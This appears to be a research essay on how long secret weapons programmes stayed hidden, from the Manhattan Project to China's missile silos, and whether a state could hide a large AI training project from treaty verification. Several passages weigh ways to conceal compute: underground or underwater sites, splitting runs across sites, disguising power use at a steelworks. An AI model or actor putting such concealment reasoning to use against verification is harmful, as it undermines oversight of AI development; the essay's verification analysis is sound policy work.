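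Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional supplier. Oak Ridge's transmission lines could carry 310 MW, about one-eighth of the Authority's capacity. So the site was a very large customer in Tennessee but would have been barely noticeable in national figures.

### Leaks, censorship and fogged film

The official history of the Manhattan Project, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached people who weren't entitled to it, or about one for every 320 people hired. Most involved careless talk, but investigators also handled about 100 suspected cases of espionage.

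Some alarms had nothing to do with the project. In 1943 Protestant ministers in the South began preaching about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. Newspapers and magazines had discussed the energy in uranium before the war, so people could know a bomb was possible without knowing that anyone was building one.

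Wartime press censorship was voluntary. The Office of Censorship gave editors long lists of topics to avoid and could rebuke them but not fine them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had to keep the lists from giving the subject away. In the account in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information*, Groves describes adding decoy words such as "yttrium". Papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford could print social notes about employees, because total silence would have made local people curious. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, was supposed to stay out of the news entirely.

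Details of the Manhattan Project appeared in the press on 13 March 1944, when the *Cleveland Press* printed an article by John Raper, a columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the article. Raper described a guarded town of 5,000 to 6,000 people at Los Alamos and named J. Robert Oppenheimer as the scientist in charge. He also mentioned explosions and workers who each made only part of an object. Officers at Los Alamos thought Raper had picked up gossip in Santa Fe and added details from *Who's Who*.

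Raper's article shows what a reporter can learn without an inside source. It was right about the place, the approximate size and the director, Oppenheimer, but it offered three guesses about the purpose: poison gas, explosives and a ray that stopped aircraft engines. A physicist could have made a better guess about the purpose, because Oppenheimer was a theoretical physicist and the journals had stopped printing papers on fission.

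Groves stopped other publications from following up on the story and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Germany and Japan seem to have done nothing with the article. Wellerstein partly credits luck for the project's secrecy, and this seems right, since Groves couldn't recall an article that had already been published.

The director of the Office of Censorship called the atomic bomb the best-kept single secret of the war. According to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein thinks the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. Both may be true, because many officials and journalists could know a little while the public, which read censored newspapers, knew almost nothing.

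According to a popular story, Kodak discovered the atomic bomb through spoiled film. The Army tested the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and told local reporters that an ammunition store had exploded. Fallout drifted east and got into river water that an Indiana paper mill used to make strawboard for Kodak's X-ray film packaging. That autumn, customers complained about fogged film, and Julian Webb, a Kodak physicist, traced the spots to radioactive material in the packaging.

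Kodak's detective work was impressive, but it came too late to expose the bomb, which the government had announced on 6 August, the day it destroyed Hiroshima. Kodak was also not really an outsider, since one of its subsidiaries ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge. The episode shows that a nuclear test can leave physical evidence more than 1,500 km away, but a film company could not have found such evidence before the test.

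The Soviet government was reading secret American research reports by 1943. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the United States with the British team, later passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin already knew what it was. For about two years, the Soviet government had known far more about the project than American voters and most members of Congress.

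### Israel's reactor at Dimona

Israel decided in 1955 to give itself the option of building nuclear weapons and signed a secret agreement with France in 1957. Workers began excavating the site near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958. The United States did not find out until 1960, although it was a friendly country with diplomats, businesspeople and scientists in Israel.

According to Cohen and Burr (2015), an American corporate official first reported the Dimona project that summer, mentioning it to US diplomats in Tel Aviv. In November Henry Gomberg, an American scientist visiting as a guest of Israel's atomic energy commission, also reported a secret nuclear project. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* includes the telegram. Both informants were outsiders whose work happened to bring them close to the project.

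When American officials asked about the site at Dimona, an Israeli finance ministry official replied, "Why, that's a textile plant", as Transcend's *U.S. Reveals It Has Known About Israel’s Nuclear Program* recounts. An official of France's atomic energy commission said that it was not helping Israel to build a nuclear power reactor, which was literally true because Dimona was not designed to generate power.

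The press reported Israel's Dimona reactor in December 1960, but establishing its purpose took much longer. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, describe an American report from that month which correctly concluded that Dimona would include a plutonium separation plant and was meant for weapons. Every later American report they know of left the question of the plant open until the late 1960s. American scientists who visited in May 1961 were told that the reactor would give Israel experience for future nuclear power stations, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*.

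Other countries did worse. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, West German intelligence told its government as late as 1985 that it had found no proof of the operational weapons mentioned in the press. The following year Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs from inside the plant. The public's lag was therefore about 30 years for the weapons, compared with five for the reactor.

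The delay in discovering Israel's reactor project mattered because Israel depended on foreign suppliers. Cohen and Burr argue that if Washington had found out a year or two earlier, it could have pressed France and Norway to withdraw, which might have ended the project. That is speculative, but a half-built reactor that relies on foreign contractors is easier to stop than a finished one.

### Iraq's enrichment plants

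In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor Iraq had bought from France. Iraq then moved its bomb effort into secret uranium enrichment. It worked on several methods at once, including centrifuges and calutrons, the large electromagnetic separators that had used most of Oak Ridge's electricity. The programme had large plants in several parts of the country, and estimates soon after the 1991 Gulf War put its cost at $7 billion to $12 billion.

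Western agencies were focused on reactors. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, a study by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, quotes a 1983 CIA assessment that found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". The agency judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. This focus was sensible, since Iraq had just lost a reactor, but it meant that nobody was looking for calutrons, which other countries had given up decades earlier.

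International inspectors didn't expose the programme either. They regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, but the rules only let them check material that Iraq had declared. In March 1990 British customs officers at Heathrow Airport caught people sending Iraq electrical parts suitable for a nuclear detonator. The parts were good evidence that Iraq wanted a bomb, but they didn't reveal the enrichment plants.

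The plants were discovered because Iraq lost the Gulf War. A defector told American officials about the calutrons in 1991, and in June UN inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Miller thinks Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic nuclear weapon. Had Iraq not invaded Kuwait, the programme might have stayed secret until its first test.

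### Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor

By 2000 outsiders could buy detailed satellite images, which they used in the next two cases. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, held a press conference in Washington and named a secret nuclear site near the town of Natanz, which it described as a plant for making nuclear fuel.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a small research organisation in Washington, then bought commercial images of the area. Its analysts recognised the site as a likely centrifuge plant with large underground halls, and published their finding that December. Iran let international inspectors in two months later. The images confirmed the location given in the tip and corrected its description of the site, but the analysts had only a small area to search. The timing was also fortunate, because workers later covered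 the halls with earth. The exile group's source is uncertain. Some journalists have reported that the tip came from Israeli intelligence, and American officials said they already knew about the site.

Independent analysts also had to be told about Iran's next plant, Fordow, before they found it. Iran built it inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its existence in September 2009, after their agencies had watched it for years, and independent analysts then found it in older commercial satellite images. Iran Watch notes that the 3,000 centrifuges Iran planned for the plant need about 32,000 square feet, roughly the area of two ice-hockey rinks.

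Syria hid a reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, inside a plain square building without a cooling tower. American officials later said their analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but couldn't identify it. In spring 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside the building that showed a reactor like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Israeli aircraft destroyed the site that September, and Syria said they had hit an unused military building.

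The Institute for Science and International Security found the probable site a few weeks later by searching commercial satellite images of the land along the river. In April 2008 the CIA published photographs taken inside the building, which left little doubt about what it had been. Again, open-source analysts found the site only after others had drawn attention to it, in this case through the bombing.

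Purchases could have provided another clue. International inspectors later established that Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can be used to make radiation-shielding concrete, between 2002 and 2006. Syria said it was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as filtering acid. The agency cancelled the remaining deliveries after the raid. These details come from Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). An outsider could perhaps have found the contradiction in 2005, but would have had little reason to compare a barite shipment with hospital building plans.

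### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning germ weapons in 1972 and founded Biopreparat the following year. Its institutes did real work on vaccines and medicines, which gave good cover to a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Making a vaccine also takes much the same fermenters, freezers and filters as making a germ weapon.

An accident nearly exposed the wider Soviet programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A Russian émigré magazine reported an outbreak within months, and in 1980 the United States publicly asked for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Several Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible because animals in the region carried the disease.

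Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk in 1992 and mapped where the anthrax victims had been on one day in April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, so the anthrax had come through the air. Outsiders had a public clue for 13 years but could not interpret it properly without access to the city and the victims' families.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the whole system. London and Washington raised it privately with Moscow. The public did not learn of the programme until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it. Biopreparat has the longest lag in the table, with 16 years passing before a foreign government learned of it and 19 before the public did.

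### China's missile silos

On 30 June 2021 *The Washington Post* reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in north-western China. One of them, Decker Eveleth, had searched satellite images from Planet Labs for large inflatable covers like those used over silos at a known Chinese training area. Yumen had many more of these covers, about three kilometres apart in a grid.

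Once analysts knew the pattern, they found other silo fields faster. In late July Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a field of about 110 silos near Hami, and in August Roderick Lee, at a US Air Force research institute, identified another near Ordos. The public learned of the Yumen field about 15 months after work began there, and of the Hami field after only about four.

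The discovery of the silos is the strongest example of open-source detection in the table, since no exile group or defector supplied the location. But the researchers were probably not the first outsiders to know. After the report on Hami, US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, remarked that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along. No public source gives the date when American intelligence first saw the silos.

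China also made little effort to hide the silos. The covers hid the details of each silo but made the whole field easier to spot from space. Some researchers suspect that China expected other countries to see the silos, because a missile force deters only those who know about it. Silos have to be outdoors, and a hundred identical shafts in a desert have few other likely purposes.

Images could not show which silos held missiles. Thermal images have a similar limit at Xiapu, where the International Panel on Fissile Materials reports that China probably started trial operation of a second breeder reactor in autumn 2026 without announcing it. Images from October are consistent with this, but the two reactors share a cooling-water outlet, so its temperature doesn't show which one is running. China had been building the second reactor openly since 2020.

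### How often open sources came first

Open sources led to the first public discovery in one of the seven cases, the Chinese silos. At Natanz and Al Kibar they confirmed or located what others had revealed. They did not reveal the other four, although in two of those a newspaper or magazine had published a real clue that nobody could interpret. Fordow would be a fifth such case if it were counted.

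The four misses all happened before 1999, when a company launched the first commercial satellite that could show objects a metre across. Open sources contributed to all three cases since then, so their recent record is much better than the overall count. But Natanz, Al Kibar and the silos were all new construction in open country, while Fordow, which Iran built after these satellites became available, was inside a mountain.

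Most of the programmes were exposed by people, including a spy, two defectors, an exile group, a businessman and a guest scientist. Several did not work for the programme they exposed, and some did not mean to expose anything. In a study of how to monitor nuclear weapons, the National Academies likewise considered human sources the surest way to find a hidden store, because instruments can detect the weapons' radiation only at short range.

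### Studies of nuclear intelligence

Researchers have also studied larger sets of cases, though most of these studies measure how accurate government estimates were, not how long detection took. Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German agencies' assessments of foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. Bollfrass reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. From the 1960s on, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates.

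Bollfrass's 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because most countries never try to build a bomb. An agency that always reported "no programme" would usually be right, and all its mistakes would be underestimates. The size of this effect depends on how many easy cases are in the sample. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American forecasts, describes the record as uneven, with errors in both directions.

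Bollfrass also found that agencies did worse on larger programmes and on those that imported heavily. The import result is surprising, because each foreign purchase is a chance to notice something, but a country with many suppliers may produce so many ordinary transactions that the important ones are hard to pick out. Inspections of civilian nuclear sites improved the estimates, even though inspectors saw only what the country had declared.

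Miller argues that civilian nuclear power attracts spies, inspectors and foreign contractors, so a government that wants to hide a bomb programme may do better without it. One of Miller's examples is North Korea, which began building a reactor in 1980. American intelligence noticed the reactor in 1982 and recognised in 1984 that it was well suited to making plutonium, but Washington was not convinced that North Korea wanted a bomb until 1989.

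Centrifuges have made nuclear programmes easier to hide. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) studied centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that a secret programme would be "enormously difficult" to detect. According to Miller, most countries that developed centrifuges without foreign help did so undetected. Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), writes that early American enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, while a centrifuge plant that could make enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator.

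The older cases may be a poor guide to how easily outsiders could find a new enrichment plant, because the inefficient technology of 1944 made Oak Ridge conspicuous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that AI research will be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, for a similar reason.

A proper study of how long secret plants stayed hidden would need a start date and a detection date for each one. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* covers 253 sensitive nuclear plants built between 1939 and 2012 and marks those that governments may have built in secret. It gives construction and operation dates, but its published description mentions no discovery dates. Adding them would be slow, and many would have to come from intelligence files that are still closed.

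### Programmes that nobody has exposed

The table includes only programmes that were exposed, so its median lag of five years leaves out any that stayed secret. The median for all secret programmes could be very different.

Suppose governments start 20 secret programmes in the same year. Ten are careless, with a 20% chance of exposure each year, and ten are careful, with a 1% chance. After 20 years, about ten careless programmes and two careful ones would be public, and the other eight would still be secret. The median time to exposure for all 20 would be more than ten years. But a historian would see only the known programmes, half of which were exposed within four years, and might conclude that such secrets don't last.

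Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain hidden. First, countries build nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which both require others to know about the weapons. Of the ten countries widely thought to have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa did not promptly disclose it. Second, a new government may reveal what an old one did. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and told the world in 1993.

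These reasons apply less well to programmes that failed or were abandoned. Sweden ended years of weapons research in 1972, but the public learned how far it had gone only in 1985, when the magazine *Ny Teknik* published an investigation. The reasons also apply poorly to weapons a country has promised not to have. The Soviet government could gain no prestige from Biopreparat and had a treaty violation to hide, which may be why that secret lasted longest.

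There is also a bias in the other direction, because historians and journalists write about surprises and pay less attention to programmes that foreign agencies spotted early. *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* (Hansen, 2011) opens with Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Iran and the Pakistani smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, all of which shocked observers. In the 1970s the United States noticed South Korea's and Taiwan's early steps towards a bomb and pressed both governments to stop. Including more cases like those would shorten the typical time before foreign governments discovered a programme, though not necessarily the time before the public did, since Washington did much of this privately.

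Recent programmes also look easier to find than they are, because only those already exposed can be counted. A programme that began in 2020 can't yet have a lag of more than seven years, while one from 1973 could have a lag of 50. The public learned of the silos after 15 months, but if another government started a programme in 2020 and hid it as well as the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat, the public would not hear of it until 2039.

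## Is a large AI training effort harder to hide than a bomb programme?

A modern bomb programme can be much smaller than a frontier AI project, but most of what it contains would alarm anyone who found it. A large training effort is easier to notice but also easier to explain away. The table compares the 100,000-H100 site from the worked example with a programme that enriches uranium in centrifuges, since a state starting on a bomb now would more likely use centrifuges, as Iran has, than the methods used at Oak Ridge.

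| Feature | Bomb programme with centrifuges | Training site with 100,000 H100s | Harder to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | About one diesel generator for one bomb's uranium a year | 174–203 MW at peak | Training |
| Size | A hall like a school cafeteria | One to two very large buildings | Training |
| Suppliers | Many engineering firms, or the state's own workshops | One dominant chip manufacturer and three makers of memory | Training |
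| Workforce | Engineers and scientists, often already in state jobs | Several hundred to a few thousand researchers, many with public careers | Training, slightly |
| Materials | Highly enriched uranium, which has few civilian uses | AI chips, which companies buy by the million | Bomb |
| Emissions | Traces of uranium | Heat and water vapour, like any data centre | Bomb |
| Proving event | Often a test explosion | None | Bomb |
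| Cover | Civilian nuclear power, which brings inspectors | Commercial data centres, which no international body inspects | Bomb |

### What gives a training effort away

The biggest difference is in power demand. The training site would need 70 to 81 generators of the size common at Virginia data centres to cover its peak, while Kemp's centrifuge plant would need one. By this measure the site is closer to Oak Ridge. A government that wanted the largest project in the world would need far more power. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a national project with 27 million H100-equivalents, which would draw 7.4 GW, more than the 5.7 GW New York City uses on average.

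A bomb programme's purchases are also easier to hide than an AI project's. Centrifuges need strong metals, vacuum pumps and electrical drives, which many firms sell and a capable state can make. Public trade data can still expose some of these purchases. In *Signals in the Noise*, a two-year pilot unrelated to the AI study of the same name, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and C4ADS used such data and machine learning to look for high-risk nuclear trade.

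A very large purchase of AI chips is bound to affect some supplier's accounts, but chips have been smuggled into China even though few companies supply them.

The workforce row may change. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) warns that AI could soon replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design a bomb and conceal the work. AI could also make that work easier to detect by improving the analysis of satellite images and trade records, and the paper leaves open which effect will be stronger. It is similarly uncertain whether AI will make a large training effort easier or harder to hide, since AI already does part of the work of AI researchers.

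### What gives a bomb programme away

Bomb programmes release radioactive traces that data centres don't. Separating plutonium releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can pick up downwind, and enrichment leaves uranium particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth. These traces are less useful to journalists than to inspectors, because centrifuge plants leak very little and reporters can't go inside to take samples.

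A power meter at a data centre can detect training hidden among ordinary inference, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed, but outsiders have no meter there.

A nuclear test is hard to miss. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* found no known major failures in the worldwide network of stations that monitors for tests. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a model in the building where it was trained, without producing a seismic signal. This difference matters less than it seems, because a state can build a bomb without a full test. South Africa did so, and the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. When a state does test, the explosion reveals the programme only after it has succeeded.

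The strongest reason to think a training effort would be easier to hide is that it could blend in with ordinary data centres. The world has only a few hundred nuclear power reactors, while Lawfare reports that data centres are multiplying at a historic pace, especially outside the United States. It also reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions of dollars on sites in Southeast Asia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* cites projections that the largest cloud companies will spend more than $1 trillion a year on infrastructure by 2027. The worked example's $5.5 billion would be about 0.5% of that, slightly less than the Manhattan Project's share of American war spending.

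Even a guarded data centre with security-cleared staff now has an ordinary explanation. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies will run a commercial AI cloud inside secure data centres for American intelligence and defence agencies. An outsider who found such a building could reasonably assume the agencies were running existing models there.

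An outsider would probably notice a training site earlier than a centrifuge plant but take longer to work out its purpose. Analysts who knew roughly where to look recognised Natanz as a likely enrichment plant from images alone, but images of a data centre would not show that it was being used for a secret training project.

### How detection weakens with size

AI training is easier to hide if the site is small, which removes much of its disadvantage compared with a bomb programme. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how easily observers could find hidden AI facilities of four sizes. They used earlier estimates of how many data centres exist to gauge how many others each site could hide among.

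| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Known data centres at least that large | Detection if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | No estimate given | Likely |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | No distinctive outside sign |

The main argument that small sites are harder to detect concerns cooling. Cooling towers and large chiller plants stand out beside a small building, but they make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. There is also less public information about a small site, because it employs fewer people and attracts less attention.

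The 10,000 figure depends on Clymer's small test of a classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one such study can show that sites of that size are detectable, but not the smallest size observers could find. Intelligence agencies may be better at detecting sites than open research suggests.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberate concealment would make it impossible to rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They describe this part of their work as under-investigated. They also argue that satellites and electricity records are independent, so using both narrows the list of suspected sites more than either one alone. The two methods are independent for an ordinary site, but a government hiding one will try to defeat both at once, so if one method fails, the other is more likely to fail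 too.

The figure will also go out of date, because cooling needs depend on power use and the compute that fits in a megawatt keeps rising. A 10 MW facility can run about 4,900 to 5,700 H100s, or 8,300 to 9,700 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) cites a trend in which chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues for three years, a 10 MW site could hold 34,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents.

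Repeating a given training run takes less power every year, so modest projects are getting easier to hide. Staying at the frontier, however, takes about five times as much compute each year. A frontier project's power demand would roughly triple annually if its training runs stayed the same length, making it more conspicuous.

### Underground, underwater and dispersed sites

A state could try to disguise a large site, hide it, or split it up. The most exotic possibility is to put it underwater. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could carry out a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed, connected to the shore by cable.

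One analysis found power and cooling manageable for an underwater training run. The run would need 150 to 200 MW, which existing types of submarine cable can carry, and seawater would remove the heat. But nobody has built an underwater data centre close to this size. A Chinese installation off Shanghai, which is only partly submerged, was operating at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

Maintenance is the main obstacle to hiding a large training effort. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many of the repairs are hands-on jobs, such as unplugging a network part and cleaning a fibre connection.

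The best evidence for underwater sites comes from a Microsoft experiment off Orkney, in which servers in a submerged capsule failed at about one-eighth of the usual rate over two years. But the capsule held 864 servers and no GPUs, and the team couldn't repair anything until it brought the capsule back up. Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

Outsiders would have their best chance of finding an underwater site while a state was building it. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables the site would need. Commercial ships normally broadcast their positions, so a journalist with ship-tracking data could follow them. Repairs would probably bring ships back. Once the site was running, it would warm the surface too little for satellites to detect in most coastal waters, and hearing it would probably require sensors within 5 to 20 km.

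Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are feasible only for a rich state that cares more about secrecy than cost or speed. They consider underground sites easier, because staff can reach the machines and the construction resembles mining or civil engineering. An observer would see a tunnel entrance and piles of rock, both of which are common.

An underground training site would still be harder to hide than Iran's plant at Fordow. Rock conceals the halls, but computers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, and 174 to 203 MW of it has to leave the site as warm air, warm water or steam. Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges gave off very little heat. Analysts could therefore look for cooling equipment, water supplies and power lines that seemed too large for the mine or tunnel they served, though nobody has published a test of this method. Sensors that detect ground vibrations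 could confirm a suspicion, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but they would have to be nearby, so they could not be used to search a whole country.

The state could also divide the project among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000. They expect training across many sites to become practical for some developers, though they say this rests on a cursory reading of the research. In their illustration, splitting a 100,000-chip run among 20 sites adds 30% to its cost, which a government could afford. The same increase would raise the cost in the worked example from $5.5 billion to about $7.2 billion.

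Each extra site raises the chance that outsiders will find at least one. If each of 20 sites independently had a 2% chance of exposure in a year, that chance would be 33%. At 5% per site, it would be 64%. But they would find a cluster of 5,000 chips, a size that many companies own, and they might have no reason to suspect that there were 19 more.

### Could scale alone make secrecy impossible?

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes giant AI data centres as hard to hide because they are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as entire power plants produce. The post summarises work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, on a scenario in which the United States and China agree to put their AI chips under mutual inspection. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

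A common reply is that a state could put the chips in an industrial site that already has a large power supply, such as a steelworks, where heavy electricity use wouldn't surprise outsiders. Teague and colleagues agree that ordinary industrial buildings are the easiest to conceal during construction, because deliveries and staff movements look normal. They add that such a site may be easier to detect than an underwater one once it is running.

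A steelworks could disguise the power demand of an AI site of about 200 MW, but it couldn't use the same electricity to make steel. Making a tonne of steel from scrap in an electric furnace takes roughly 400 to 500 kWh, so 200 MW running all year could produce about 3.5 to 4.4 million tonnes. If the steelworks kept its power supply but stopped selling that much steel, its customers, competitors and scrap dealers would be puzzled, and journalists who cover the industry might hear about it. If the state kept the furnaces running, it would need extra power for the chips. Either way, it would have to add cooling equipment, because furnaces and servers get rid of heat in different ways.

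The reply fails at the scale of Epoch AI's hypothetical national project, which would need 7.4 GW. No steelworks has that much power to spare, and the largest nuclear power station in the world has a capacity of 7.1 GW. Chips would be an even bigger problem, because the project would need 27 million H100-equivalents, while the unattributed stock at the end of 2025 was probably closer to one million.

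The AI Futures Project estimated that a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before an agreement could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This estimate appears in a passage quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*. The group calls its model a best guess and says its members had different intuitions.

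If the same percentages applied to the roughly 54 million H100-equivalents that the world may have at the end of 2026, a hidden project could have between 54,000 and 760,000 of them. The worked example is near the bottom of that range. The estimate assumes that the American government is searching, with spies, its own satellites and the cooperation of chip companies. A newspaper would be very unlikely to do as well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists satellite images and open-source information only as "less robust" supplements to methods such as monitoring devices on chips, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

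The scale argument therefore holds for a government trying to outspend every AI company in the world. It is much weaker for a government content with 100 to 200 megawatts, which is enough to train a strong model but not to lead the field for long.

### Would exposure come in time?

In the seven weapons cases, the public learned of the programme after a median of five years and a minimum of about 15 months. An AI project moves faster than most of those programmes did. Companies took 1 to 3.6 years to bring the largest sites from the start of construction to a gigawatt, and most data centres take 18 to 30 months. A project might then need about a year for experiments and its final training run.

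| How the state gets its computing | Time to a finished model | Exposure after 15 months | Exposure after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a new gigawatt site | 2–4.6 years | Before the model is finished | Too late |
| Builds a new site for 100,000 H100s | 2.5–3.5 years | Before the model is finished | Too late |
| Takes over chips in a working data centre | About 1 year | Too late | Too late |

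These times are rough. A developer can shorten them by training in the first buildings while workers finish the others. Planning adds time before construction starts, and it counts towards the detection lag, which starts when the programme does. A state that spent a year planning a gigawatt site and built it very slowly could still be finishing its model when a five-year detection lag ended.

Bomb programmes have often been detected late, but still in time. Baker reports that inspectors under the main nuclear treaty repeatedly failed to find undeclared sites, but governments abandoned the weapons programmes behind those sites, or others discovered them, before they produced a bomb. Iraq hid its enrichment effort for nine years and probably still needed a few more to build a bomb. In nine years, a secret AI project would have time to train several generations of models.

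Inspectors also had tips from national intelligence agencies, which journalists can't count on. Baker found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that these tips appear to be irreplaceable when the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for undeclared sites.

The largest projects give the most warning because they may need new power plants. Based on past experience, Epoch AI expects a plant of more than 3 GW to take around five years to build, though it thinks strong government backing could shorten this considerably. A project that needed such a plant would be visible for years before it could use all its chips, but there would be no such warning if a government took over existing chips.

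How early people need to discover a secret project depends on what they want to do about it. A legislature that wants to stop the spending has to find out before the government buys the chips, which account for most of the cost. A rival government that wants to prevent the model has until the end of the final training run. Israel's raid on Al Kibar eliminated the reactor there, but destroying a training site after the final run would not eliminate the model, because the state could have copied the weights to other computers. Voters and courts could still limit how the government used the model, and its developers would still need a lot of compute to run it and train the next one.

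Late exposure would also matter less if hidden projects made slow progress. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a state with a secret 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That would leave time even for a lag as long as Iraq's. The calculation assumes that inspectors watch nearly all other chips and that the two governments control the pace of AI progress. Without such an agreement, competition from companies with far more compute would also hold the project back, but it could copy their published methods and start from models whose weights anyone can download. A secret project inside a leading company would not have these disadvantages, because it would start with the best methods and could use much more than 1.5% of the world's compute.

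## How should scattered clues be weighed, and do any point to a secret project now?

Almost every clue an outsider could find, from heavy electricity use to a gap in someone's publications, has an innocent explanation. A clue is still evidence of a secret project if it turns up more often when there is one than when there isn't. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often it turns up. For example, a clue that outsiders would see 20% of the time with a secret project and 5% of the time without one has a likelihood ratio of 4.

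### Combining clues

An analyst starts with a prior, which is the probability of a project before any of the clues, and turns it into odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Each clue then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

Odds after the clues = odds before × ratio of clue A × ratio of clue B × …

In this invented example, an analyst gives a country a 1% chance of having a secret AGI project and then notices three things about one of its public research institutes.

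| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| The institute uses a new data centre whose owner nobody can identify | 1.5 | 1.5 to 99 | 1.5% |
| A dozen of its language-model specialists stop publishing | 4 | 6 to 99 | 6% |
| Its staff stop travelling abroad | 2 | 12 to 99 | 11% |

The three clues make the project 11 times as likely as before, but it still probably doesn't exist.

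These ratios are all guesses, because nobody has a set of known secret AGI projects to measure them from. Lowering every ratio by a third would give a result of about 3.5%, and raising every ratio by a third would give 22%.

The prior matters even more. With the same clues, an analyst who started at 0.1% would end at about 1%, and one who started at 10% would end at 57%. Two analysts can therefore agree about every clue and still disagree about whether the project exists. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025), Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, sorts people who work on AI and national security into three camps and calls those with the most aggressive assumptions "Sprinters". A Sprinter would probably expect any capable government to be racing for AGI, and so start with a higher prior than a Skeptic would.

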